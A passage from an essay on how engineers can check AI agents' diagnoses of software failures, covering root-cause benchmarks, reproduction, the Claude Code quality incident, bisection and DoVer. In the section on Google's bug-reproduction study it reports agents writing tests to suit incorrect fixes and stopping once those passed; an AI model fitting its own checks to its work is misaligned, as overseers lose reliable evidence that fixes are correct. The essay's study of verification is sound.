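An August 2026 study by Lu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that choosing a checker good enough to have found the fault alone would avoid all this. They analysed 5,000 investigations from ten combinations of an agent program and a model. Each agent named a root cause and drew a map of how the fault had spread. The researchers gave the services on the map and the links between them separate scores from 0 to 1, deducting marks from each for anything missing or invented.

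All the agents did worse on links than on services. Even when they had named the right root cause, no combination of agent and model averaged more than 0.67 for links. One agent program, ThinkDepth.ai, found the root cause in 79.2% of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and in 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But among the correct diagnoses, it explained how the fault had spread about equally well with either model, scoring 0.66 and 0.67 for links.

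These scores may understate what the agents knew, since each agent drew its map in a final summary after a long investigation. The models also date from February 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Still, the results suggest that finding a fault and knowing its causal path are partly separate skills. If so, an investigator's approval is good evidence about the fault's location but weaker evidence about its causal path.

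### Questions that an outsider can ask

Lu and colleagues also examined all 154 cases in which ThinkDepth.ai was wrong, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. The same few defects recurred. The table pairs some of them with a question that might have revealed each one.

| Question for an auditor | Defect | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent test the claimed link between two services? | Untested link | 54.0% | 68.3% |
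| Did it compare the data with a healthy period? | No baseline | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did it check the memory, processor or restarts of the services involved? | Resources unchecked | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Did it take missing data as a sign of health? | Silence read as health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Did it blame the most conspicuous service? | Victim mistaken for cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Did it understand which side of a request an error came from? | Data misread | 86.0% | 61.5% |

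The percentages are shares of each model's wrong diagnoses, and one diagnosis can have several defects. An auditor could ask most of these questions about a system they had never seen. For instance, the list of an agent's queries shows whether it compared the incident with the previous day. Data misreading is harder to spot. When one service calls another and the call fails, both may record an error, and the auditor has to understand what each record means to tell which service is at fault. Data misreading was also the most common defect for the stronger model.

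The researchers knew the true fault when they looked for these defects, so an auditor who doesn't know it would probably find fewer. A defect also doesn't prove that a diagnosis is wrong, since on a second set of failures, correct diagnoses had 0.71 kinds of defect on average, compared with 3.29 for wrong ones.

The same team turned the list into a tool, DiagGuard. Before the investigation starts, it gives the agent a profile of the available data and a list of checks that agents tend to skip. Once the agent has drafted an answer, DiagGuard makes the agent reconcile the draft with the evidence it has collected. The share of correct diagnoses rose in all 14 combinations of agent program, model and benchmark that the team tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. In a test that the team repeated five times, accuracy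 rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, so nearly half of the diagnoses were still wrong.

Untested links fell from 57.3% of investigations to 44.7%, and cases where an agent gave up on a source of evidence after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. Data misreading did not fall (11.8% before and 13.6% after, a difference that could be due to chance). General rules seem to help an agent collect evidence it would have skipped, but to do little for an agent that has the evidence and misunderstands it. I expect the same of a human auditor working from a checklist.

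### When the readable story is wrong

One failure from the DiagGuard tests shows how much an outsider can check. The researchers slowed a storage machine's disk, and the only visible effect was that some requests took longer. Without DiagGuard, the agent blamed the advertising service because its data looked abnormal, but that service was chronically noisy. An auditor who knew nothing about storage but asked whether the data had looked just as bad before the incident would have had reason to reject the diagnosis. Finding the real cause would still have taken an investigation.

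Palcuie's case, from March 2026, required the checker to understand more. Claude mistook the loss of a store of results for a rise in demand. Comparing the load with the previous day's would have supported this wrong diagnosis, because the load really had risen. To see the error, a checker had to know that the store existed and that losing it creates extra work. That is much less than an investigator knows about the whole service, but a checker who doesn't know it has no obvious reason to ask, and in an AI-built system there may be no person who knows it.

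A diagnosis can also be wrong because there was no incident to explain. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark that the company Causely published in May, includes a test for this. Agents answer questions about two versions of an application, one with a defect in its payment service and one without. When asked about current problems in the healthy version, they should answer that there are none. A reader who assumed there was an incident could find an invented explanation convincing.

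Automatic graders can have the same weakness as a reader, even though they have the correct answer to compare against. Many benchmarks score a diagnosis by how closely its wording resembles that answer, and *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) objects that this can hide partial errors.

### What the agent never looked at

An auditor who follows all the evidence in an explanation may still miss the fault if the agent searched in the wrong place. This problem recurs in *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which collects 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, programs that run across many machines. The agents received the bug report, any attached logs and the code from before the fix, and had to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three human annotators had worked out the correct blocks from the actual fix.

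The best model, GPT-6 Astra, identified an average of 86.1% of the faulty files and 72.6% of the faulty blocks. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, at 84.5% and 71.8%. About half of the blocks that each model named were not among the annotated causes, but some of these answers may still be right. The researchers examined 20 diagnoses by an earlier model, GPT-5.4, that had missed every annotated block. Four described the mechanism correctly but blamed a different point in it, and the other 16 were incorrect or incomplete. As with the two possible causes of the `find` bug, there may be more than one reasonable place to put the blame.

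The models did far better when the bug report named the faulty function. For reports with no record of a crash site, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty blocks if the report named the function and 65.6% if it named neither the function nor its file. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this to "tunnel vision", in which an agent settles early on a plausible local explanation and rarely reconsiders. Of the 124 investigations whose steps they could follow, only 26 ended with a diagnosis outside the first two files the agent opened.

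One bug in ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of machines coordinate, shows how this happens. The bug report emphasised the quorum, the majority of machines that have to agree on a change. Agents therefore tended to search only the folder containing the quorum code, but the faulty file was in the folder above it. Their keyword searches missed it, and they arrived at what the researchers call a "wrong but coherent diagnosis". Everything such an explanation cites may be real, so to reject it, a checker has to consider what the agent didn't search. The list of the agent's queries is more useful for this than its explanation.

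In another ZooKeeper bug, the decisive error was on one line of a log. Successful and unsuccessful agents both opened the log early. The successful ones searched it for the word "Exception", while the others read particular lines or searched for messages about elections, and found errors that didn't matter. Finding the right line took a different search but no special understanding.

Small choices of this kind can decide the outcome, so the same model may give different diagnoses of the same bug. GPT-6 Astra's results varied substantially across three attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs, and Opus 5.5's on 19. Asking the model again is therefore an easy check that requires no understanding of the system. Disagreement between attempts is a good reason to look more closely. It is stronger evidence of a wrong diagnosis than agreement is of a right one, because the same misleading report may have led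 every attempt to the same folder.

### What diagnostic help does to people

Good help improves people's work. Jahan and colleagues built a tool that measures the parts of a transformer (the kind of model behind current chatbots) during training, then reports a faulty component, a root cause, and the measurements that support them. The tool is a trained classifier, not a chatbot. In a study, 21 participants chose the right repair 57.1% of the time without the tool and 83.3% with it.

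An AI diagnosis that wrongly calls a part healthy may do more harm than one that wrongly blames it, since blame at least prompts somebody to look. In a focus group for *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), one practitioner said of an agent's remark that something looked normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". The participants also complained that the root-cause section sometimes just repeated the error messages. They preferred to start from the evidence when investigating failures in the test framework, though the stated root cause could be useful in meetings.

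*ARGUS* (2026) reports interviews with six engineers at one company about an AI tool for Kubernetes failures. The engineers checked each command the tool suggested before running it. This is sensible, but it checks only the action, and a command can be safe to run even if the explanation behind it is false. The sample is small, and the engineers may have been polite about the tool because it came from their own organisation.

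Longer explanations don't seem to be a simple remedy. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations made software engineers trust an AI reviewer more. Yet the engineers followed its advice most often when the explanations were moderately detailed, and rejected it more often when they were the most detailed. People's stated trust in a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether they will accept its advice. The study didn't examine how the level of explanation interacts with whether the advice is right, which is the most important question here.

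The effort needed to correct an AI also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked 2,784 people to extract greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports, with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra work. Copying figures is very different from debugging, but rejecting a diagnosis usually takes much more work than correcting a number, because the engineer then has to find the real cause.

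*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014) provides the clearest evidence that bad help can be worse than little help. Tao and colleagues had 95 participants debug programs with different kinds of assistance. Those who received low-quality patches did worse than those who received only the location of the bug. A patch implies a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can direct attention away from the cause. People given only a location have to work out the mechanism themselves.

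AI agents may have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues gave a repair agent diagnoses of differing quality for six bugs. The agent edited the faulty block in 50.0% of attempts with good diagnoses, 11.1% with no diagnosis, and 0% with poor diagnoses. Six bugs are too few to make the exact figures reliable, but if the pattern holds, a bad diagnosis is worse than none, and diagnoses shouldn't be passed on to an agent by default.

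### Who should respond first?

These findings bear on a dispute about how to handle incidents. The engineer Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first and call people only for novel cases. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about how software systems fail, expects this to lead to stranger incidents.

Tane's proposal has considerable merit, because agents already handle many familiar failures well. On the ticket service, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the faults that Wang and colleagues had rated easy and 89% of those rated medium. Waking an engineer for all of these would be wasteful. But GPT-5 correctly diagnosed none of the hard faults, such as delays and lost data in the network, so people clearly have a role too.

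Part of Hochstein's prediction follows almost automatically. If agents resolve the familiar incidents, the ones that reach people will be stranger on average, even if strange incidents become no more common. The engineers who receive them will also have had less practice. As Palcuie's case suggests, a checker often needs a particular fact about how the system works, and handling routine incidents is one way engineers learn such facts. A defender of Tane's view could answer that engineers no longer woken for routine failures have more time to study the system, but that would require somebody to set the time aside for them.

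The proposal's weakest point is that the agent itself has to decide whether a case is novel. In Palcuie's case, Claude mistook a lost store for an ordinary shortage of servers, so it would have had no reason to call anyone. Tunnel vision is another form of the same error. The length of an investigation may be a better signal than the agent's own sense of novelty, since Lu and colleagues found that failed investigations ran up to 11.4 rounds of queries longer on average than successful ones. Disagreement between repeated attempts is another possible signal. Neither would catch an agent that is quickly and consistently wrong. To find out how often that happens, a company could have engineers fully investigate a random sample of the incidents that agents had closed. This would also give the engineers some of the practice they would lose if Hochstein's argument is right.

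A middle option is for the agent to investigate and a person to decide. The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, describes an engineer who makes the decision from a finished brief. This is a vendor's account of how its own kind of product should work, and it doesn't establish how often such decisions are right. How much the engineer can check depends on what the brief contains. If it gives only a cause, a confident explanation and a recommended fix, the engineer can do little more than judge whether the explanation sounds plausible. The engineer could check considerably more if the brief also included the queries the agent ran (including those that returned nothing), a comparison with a healthy period, and a list of the components the agent never examined.

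## Reproducing the failure

A brief could also include steps that reproduce the failure. An engineer can try them before reading any explanation. The result shows whether the symptom is real and under what conditions it occurs, but not why.

### What a reproduction establishes

Anyone who can type a command and knows what `-mtime -2` is supposed to list can run the three-file test for the `find` bug in a few seconds, without knowing anything about the source code. This matters for an AI-built system because somebody usually knows what the system is for, even if nobody knows the code.

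Trying to reproduce a reported failure is also the easiest way to catch invented faults. Suppose an AI reports that a program loses data whenever a file name contains a space. An engineer who wanted to refute this by reading would have to find and understand all the code that handles file names. Saving such a file and checking whether its data is still there is much quicker. If it is, the AI has to state further conditions or withdraw the claim.

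A failed reproduction is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a real fault may depend on a condition that nobody has mentioned, such as a nearly full disk. It is a reason to ask for more detail.

A successful reproduction supports every diagnosis that predicts the same result. The three-file test, for example, can't distinguish the correct diagnosis of the `find` bug from the ungrounded one about minus signs.

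### From a complaint to a short test

The engineer starts by installing the version that failed, with the same settings. In a distributed system this may mean installing the right version of dozens of services, and during a gradual release two copies of the same service can differ. Feature flags and experiments can make one version behave differently for two users. With an AI system, the version includes the model and the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. The provider may change some of this on its own servers, and the user can't restore the old version there.

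The inputs and the state come next. State is whatever the system has kept from earlier, such as database records, open sessions and stored results. Bug reports often leave it out. *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026) tested an AI that turned bug reports about web applications directly into scripts. The scripts reproduced the failures in only 1.34% to 4.82% of the reports, depending on the dataset. Typical obstacles were missing setup and pages that change while in use.

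Setup is also a major obstacle to reproducing bugs in a harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools and memory. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to reproduce harness bugs from public reports. With the most successful of three models, the tool built a working environment for 93 of 225 bugs and reproduced 63 (28%), so most of the failures occurred during setup.

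The engineer then has to control randomness. Many programs generate random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so reusing the seed repeats the same sequence. But a seed doesn't control the order in which messages arrive over a network, and some failures in distributed systems appear only when messages arrive in one rare order. An AI model usually generates text partly at random. Even with a fixed seed, parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then make the total slightly different. This occasionally changes a word, which can change the rest of the answer.

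AgentBug-Smith avoids this problem by letting tests replace the model with a stand-in that needs no outside service. This works if the fault is in the harness, but a stand-in can't reproduce a fault in the model's own behaviour. For that, the engineer has to compare how often the failure occurs over many runs, because a single run can't show a change in the failure rate. Suppose a coding model succeeds on 70% of tasks and a change lowers this to 67%. By a standard calculation, the engineer needs about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

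After running the test, the engineer compares the result with the report, because a program can fail for an unrelated reason, such as a missing library. *XAgent* (2026) describes a precaution in which an AI agent writes one script that should trigger the failure and a similar one that should work. If both behave as expected, a broken installation probably didn't cause the failure.

Finally, the engineer shrinks the case by removing parts of the input as long as the same symptom remains. A failure triggered by a 10,000-line file may need only three of those lines to reproduce, which anyone can read. Shrinking is harder when each cut also changes something else. Using fewer machines alters the timing of a distributed system, and deleting the middle of a long conversation changes the context an AI model responds to.

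### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A failure in Claude Code shows how several of these obstacles can combine. Claude Code is an AI-built system by the definition used here. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). By June, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was putting the figure at 100% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). Both figures come from the company that sells the tool, and neither shows who wrote the lines that failed.

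In early March, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude's work had become worse. It eventually traced them to three separate changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | Symptom | What a reproduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent | The new default setting |
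| Clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetting, repetition, odd choices of tool | A session resumed after more than an hour, without the experiments that hid the fault |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | A broader set of coding tests |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

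The change of 26 March was the hardest to find. Claude reasons before it acts, and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the reason for each edit is available to Claude later. The servers also keep each session's stored results, the kind that mattered in Palcuie's incident, but discard them after a period of inactivity. A user who returns to an old session must then wait and pay for the servers to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to shorten that conversation by removing old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session idle for more than an hour.

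The causal path ran as follows:

1. A session stayed idle for over an hour, and the user resumed it.
2. Claude Code told the server to keep only the most recent block of reasoning, as intended.
3. It repeated this instruction on every later turn, which was the fault.
4. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from its current piece of work.
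5. Claude carried on, with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing.

Repeatedly removing text also meant that the servers couldn't reuse their stored work. Anthropic says it believes this caused separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, but it expresses more certainty about the cause of the forgetfulness.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. But a tester who opened a new session, tried a few tasks and closed it would never have seen the fault.

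Two unrelated experiments made the fault even harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that staff were using different builds from the public. An engineer who matched only the version number could have followed a customer's steps exactly and seen nothing wrong.

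Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the root cause, and released the fix on 10 April. It says that users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" made it possible to identify and fix the problems. Some of them had felt "gaslit", according to the Fortune coverage that InfoQ cites, because the company's initial response implied that nothing was wrong. The postmortem doesn't say that an AI made the diagnosis and doesn't describe the test that confirmed it, so the case is evidence of how hard reproduction can be, but not of how well AI diagnoses faults.

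In one small experiment on AI checkers, Anthropic had its automated reviewer re-examine the faulty code changes. With access to all the code repositories it needed, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. So a checker can find a fault that is very hard to reproduce by reading the code, if the model is capable enough and can see the relevant code. As a result, Anthropic began giving its reviewer access to additional repositories.

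But this was a single bug, and Anthropic already knew it was there. The postmortem doesn't report how many attempts each model had, or how often Opus 4.7 flags harmless changes as bugs. Opus 4.7 also came out on 16 April, three weeks after the faulty change shipped.

A later incident was much easier to reproduce. LiteLLM is software that passes requests from programs such as Claude Code to AI models at various providers. In July, one of its updates stopped some customers' sessions from reusing stored text. The answers were still correct, but LiteLLM (2026) reports that the share of requests that could use stored text fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and that daily spending doubled or tripled. A customer sent a detailed report on 8 July, and LiteLLM's developers reproduced the failure and found its root cause the same day. This was easier because the customer and the developers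 could both measure the large drop in reuse, whereas a complaint that "Claude seems forgetful" might describe one unlucky session.

### A diagnosis from logs alone

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a user's complaint about Claude Code that includes a diagnosis written by Claude, based on its analysis of 6,852 recorded sessions. InfoQ attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD.

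The logs contained plenty of evidence of the symptom. Claude had gone from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read had risen from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis pointed to reduced reasoning as the cause. It stressed that the decline coincided with a change that hid Claude's reasoning from the logs, and that a user had reported worse quality on 8 March, the day the share of hidden reasoning passed half.

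Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only what users could see. He suggested that Claude may have failed to account for reasoning that still took place but did not appear in the logs. That would be the reverse of an error Lu and colleagues found, in which agents treated missing data as a sign of health.

The analysis was more careful than this reply implies, because it estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from another field in the logs. It found that the length had already fallen by about two thirds in late February, before the hiding began. Cherny named two other changes, on 9 February and in early March, that would have affected how long Claude reasoned. The analysis may therefore have been right that Claude was reasoning less but wrong to connect this with the hiding. The fault of 26 March can't explain a decline that began in February, though it may have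 contributed in the last week of the data, which end on 1 April.

Nobody could have settled this from the logs alone, because several things changed in the same weeks, and the user had also started running many more sessions at once. A setting in Claude Code turns the display of reasoning back on, so a controlled comparison was possible by running the same tasks with the setting on and off, enough times to allow for chance. If the results were equally poor either way, hiding the reasoning was not the cause.

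### When the diagnosing AI writes the test

An engineer who asks an AI for a reproduction usually gets a test, a short program that should fail while the fault is present. *SWE-Tester* (2026) uses a common definition, under which a test reproduces a reported problem if it fails on the code before the developers' fix and passes on the code after it. Researchers can apply both conditions to old bugs, but an engineer checking a new diagnosis has no correct fix yet and can see only that the test fails.

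A test can fail because it checks the AI's hypothesis about where the repair belongs, without reproducing the reported failure. Suppose an AI concludes that `get_comp_type` should never move the pointer, and writes a test that calls the function and checks that the pointer hasn't moved. The test fails on the faulty program and passes once the AI rewrites the function. But it would still fail after the developer's fix, which didn't change the function.

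In that example the diagnosis is at least reasonable, but a mistaken AI can do the same thing. If it believed that `find` should round file ages up instead of down, it could write a test that requires rounding up, see it fail, change the arithmetic and see it pass. The engineer would see what looks like a reproduction followed by a successful repair, even though the minus sign would still get lost.

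Some tools are designed to build their tests from a diagnosis. *ReProAgent* (2026) locates the bug and analyses its root cause before it plans and writes a test. *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) relies less on a single guess. It asks a model for several possible causes, some mutually exclusive, and writes a test for each. It then revises each test until the test fails in a way that matches the report. It reproduced 84 of 276 reported problems (30.4%). But a language model also decides whether a failure matches the report, so this protection depends on another AI's judgment.

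### How often the tests are right

The most direct measurement is a Google study by Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*. The researchers gave an AI agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro 120 bugs that people had reported at the company. Developers had already fixed each bug and written a test that reproduced it, but the researchers kept both the fix and the test from the agent, which had to write its own. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug under each of three instructions: write the test first, write the fix first, or choose the order freely.

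The researchers then selected the tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's own fix, a result that would impress an engineer. About half of these tests failed on the developers' correct fix. The pass rate was 53% when the agent had been told to write the test first, 45% when it could choose the order, and 44% when it had been told to write the fix first.

That doesn't mean half of the diagnoses were wrong, because a test may fail on a good fix if the developers solved the problem in another way, as in the `find` example. But in a sample of failed attempts, the researchers also found agents that had misdiagnosed the root cause or fitted the fix and the test to each other. Sometimes the agent wrote a test to suit an incorrect fix, then stopped looking further when the test passed.

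A test of this kind still has some value. Across all the instructions, 17% to 18% of the agent's attempts contained a fix that passed the developers' test. Among attempts whose own test failed before the fix and passed after it, 43% to 48% did. The researchers also had an AI reviewer read the bug report and the test's output and judge whether the failure was the reported one. Keeping only the attempts the reviewer approved raised the rate only slightly, to between 45% and 50%.

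Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, asked why such tests go wrong. They took 994 tests that two tools had written for public bug reports and sorted the 435 invalid ones by hand:

- 258 had mechanical faults. Most of these couldn't run in the test environment or used a software library incorrectly.
- 158 used the wrong input, checked the wrong thing or never created the conditions for the bug.
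- 19 misunderstood what the report asked for.

Outright misunderstanding was therefore rare. Many of the mechanical faults should also be easy to spot, because the error message is unrelated to the complaint, though a checker that looked only at whether the test failed would accept them. The middle group is more troublesome. One report described a crash in Astropy, a library for astronomers, and the test required the program to return an empty list. A list of valid file formats would also have been correct, so the test could have rejected a good repair.

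How often the tests were invalid depended heavily on both the method and the model. AssertFlip, which writes a passing test and then reverses what it checks, produced invalid tests 17.1% of the time with GPT-5-mini. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, did so 39.2% of the time with the same model, although it also wrote many more tests (464 against 263). With the older GPT-4o-mini, 91.8% of OpenHands' tests were invalid. These are small models. Stronger ones probably make fewer mechanical errors, but their tendency to build their own hypothesis into a test may not fall as much.

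Tests that satisfy both halves of the usual definition seem trustworthy. The AgentBug-Smith researchers inspected 75 bugs that their tool had reproduced by this standard and judged 74 of the reproductions valid. But the AI that wrote those tests had seen the developers' fix, and an engineer with a new failure has no fix to show it.

The engineer can still remove much of the bias by getting the test before anyone proposes a cause, ideally from the person who reported the problem or from an AI that sees only the report. The test should check what a user would see. The three-file test does this. It doesn't refer to `get_comp_type` or a pointer, and it would pass after any repair that makes `find` list the right file. If the diagnosing AI has already written a test, the engineer can compare it with the original complaint and consider whether a correct program could fail it.

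## Testing the claimed cause by changing it

When a reproduction fits two diagnoses, as it does with the `find` bug, an engineer can tell them apart by making a change that would have a different effect under each. Here, the engineer can restore the pointer by hand before the second call and run the program once. If the program loses the minus sign because `get_comp_type` moves the pointer, `-mtime -2` should now list yesterday's file. If the function can't recognise a minus sign at all, the output should stay the same.

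### What an intervention adds to the records

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, start from the but-for definition of a cause and conclude that studying the record of a failed run can rule out a cause, but only an experiment can establish one. Records show which events occur together, but a third event may have caused both. In Palcuie's incident, for example, load and errors rose together because the service had lost its stored results. When an engineer sets a value by hand, its usual causes no longer determine it. If the symptom then changes and nothing else differs between the runs, the new value caused the change.

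A pattern can separate cases perfectly without being the cause of a model's behavior. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) investigated why a language model sometimes invents facts about things that don't exist. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separated questions about real and fake things without error. If this direction controlled when the model refused to answer, pushing the activations along it should have produced more refusals, but it produced fewer refusals and more invented facts.

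Engineers have to write down the prediction before the run, because an explanation in ordinary language can fit almost any result afterwards. Suppose an engineer adds servers during Palcuie's incident and the errors fall by a third. Someone who believes demand has risen can call this confirmation. If the errors don't fall, the same person can say demand has risen even further. A useful prediction includes the planned change, the expected result, the number of runs, and the result that would count against the diagnosis.

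It should also state what will stay the same. Restoring the pointer in `find` should correct `-mtime -2` and `-mtime +2` but not change `-mtime 2`, which already worked. A change that disturbed the program more generally might alter all three. An engineer who can't judge an AI's explanation of the code can still compare a predicted list of files with the actual one.

### Searches that need no understanding

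Interventions can also find a cause that nobody has proposed. Two mechanical searches do this without requiring anyone to understand the system. Both need a working version, a failing version, and a test that tells them apart.

Bisection searches a program's history for the change that caused a failure. Git, which most software teams use to store versions of their code, has a command for it. The engineer marks an old version as good and a recent one as bad, and Git selects a version about halfway between them to test. If that version fails, the search continues in the earlier half, and otherwise in the later half. Searching a thousand versions takes about ten tests. A script can run the tests, and the engineer can tell Git to skip a version that won't build.

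The method assumes that the failure began at one point and then persisted, and that the test detects it every time. If a bad version fails in only one run out of five, a single run will usually pass, and the search will continue in the wrong half. To keep the total risk of this error below 5%, the engineer would need about 24 runs at each of the ten steps.

Delta debugging, the method that Cleve and Zeller describe, does not need the changes to be in order. It repeatedly tries to discard part of a set of changes while keeping the failure. Suppose eight changes separate a working version from a failing one, and the failure needs changes 3 and 6 together:

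1. The search applies each half of the changes by itself. Neither version fails, so it divides the changes into quarters.
2. No quarter fails by itself, but the version without changes 1 and 2 still fails, so the search discards those two.
3. In the same way it discards changes 7 and 8, then 4, then 5.
4. Without change 3 or change 6 the failure disappears, so the search stops and reports both.

Bisection would have reported only change 6, because the first version to contain both changes is the one that added it.

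Cleve and Zeller tried the method on a single 178,000-line change to GDB, a debugging program, which they split into 8,721 pieces. Most combinations of pieces produced no usable program, so nearly all the tests were unresolved. The search still found the one responsible piece after 470 tests. Grouping pieces of the same function reduced this to 97 tests, or about four hours on a computer of the time. In the worst case the method needs n² + 3n tests for n changes, which here would have been about 76 million. The same procedure can shrink a failing input, and it reduced a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines to one.

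The search guarantees only that removing any single remaining change stops it from reproducing the failure; removing two at once might not. *Causal Testing* (2018) adds that, because changes interact, there may be several sets of changes that can't be reduced further, and the search returns only one of them.

Neither search shows how the change leads to the symptom, and the change may not contain the fault. For example, doubling the number of tasks that a program runs at once may expose an old error in how the tasks share data. Bisection will identify the doubling, and undoing it will cure the symptom but leave the error in place. The identified change can also be too large to be useful. If the only versions of Bun available were those before and after its million-line translation, bisection would identify the whole translation, and delta debugging would need a way to apply half of it.

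Still, these searches suit an AI-built system because their results don't depend on anyone's explanation of the code. The engineer mainly has to be sure that the test detects the right symptom.

### DoVer: testing a diagnosis by editing the run

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, there is often no successful run to compare with the failed one. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore had an AI propose a cause, then tested the proposal by editing the failed run and continuing it from the edit. They worked mainly with Magentic-One, a system in which an "orchestrator" agent makes a plan and instructs other agents, such as WebSurfer, which browses the web. The tasks were questions that required research.

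The method, also called DoVer (short for "do, then verify"), has five steps:

1. An AI splits the log wherever the orchestrator made a new plan. Each part, called a trial, is one attempt at the task.
2. For each failed trial, an AI states a hypothesis that names an agent, a step and a reason for the failure.
3. An AI turns the hypothesis into an edit. The edit rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction it gave to another agent.
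4. The system restores its state from just before that step, makes the edit and continues from there. It does this three times, because the agents don't behave identically each time.
5. The researchers classify the hypothesis by what happened in the three replays.

For the last step they also needed a measure of partial success. An AI reduced a human solution of each task to at most five milestones, and another judged how many milestones each run had reached. An AI also judged whether the agents had carried out the edit. The hypothesis was then:

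- **validated** if at least two of the three replays completed the task;
- **partially validated** if fewer than two completed it, but at least two carried out the edit and advanced by a further 20% of the milestones;
- **refuted** if fewer than two completed it and at least two carried out the edit, but progress did not exceed 20%;
- **inconclusive** in all other cases.

One milestone out of five is exactly 20%, so the second and third rules overlap there. The results for the three sets of research tasks follow.

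| Tasks | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

One refuted hypothesis came from a task to find when the Tri-Rail train that carried the most passengers on 27 May 2019 was due to arrive in Pompano Beach, Florida. The AI blamed WebSurfer for failing to find a data file. The edit told WebSurfer to open that file, and the agents complied but still failed the task. WebSurfer had already opened the file in the original run, so a person reading the log could have rejected the diagnosis without a replay. The replay let the system reject the diagnosis without anyone noticing this.

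In one inconclusive case, the edit told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, which had a link to a scientific paper. WebSurfer had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead, so the edit did not test the hypothesis. After the researchers added the missing tool and repaired the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits could solve this task and two others that had been inconclusive.

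These percentages describe old models. GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the hypotheses and edits, and GPT-5 judged progress and whether the agents had complied. Newer models would probably carry out more of the edits, leaving fewer inconclusive results. The setting was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the AIs that wrote the hypotheses and edits saw the correct answer to the task, which an engineer with a new failure usually doesn't have. They were instructed not to reveal it in the edit.

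A hypothesis may also be validated partly by luck. If an agent would succeed in 30% of replays without any edit, it has a 22% chance of succeeding in at least two out of three. Ma and colleagues could have measured this effect by replaying trials from the same step without an edit, but they don't report doing so. The problem is probably small for AssistantBench, where the system had failed 26 of 28 tasks. It could be much larger in another experiment with mathematics problems, where 49% of the edited replays succeeded. The original system had solved 91% of 2,400 problems on the first attempt, so retrying without an edit might have solved many of the rest.

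Replaying a failure also takes preparation before the failure happens. The published logs of earlier failures contained only the agents' messages, which were not enough to restore a run, so the researchers had to collect new failures. For the system used in the mathematics experiment, one engineer, with AI help, spent a few days writing roughly a thousand lines of code to save the conversation and settings after every turn.

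### Which step was the root cause?

Researchers usually grade an AI's diagnosis of a failed agent run against a label written by people. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 such labels in Who&When, a widely used collection of failures, and found 14 of them doubtful. In nine of these cases, the run contained several attempts, each of which might have failed for its own reason. In five, the trouble lay between two agents. In seven, the researchers could find no clear error at the step that the label named. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

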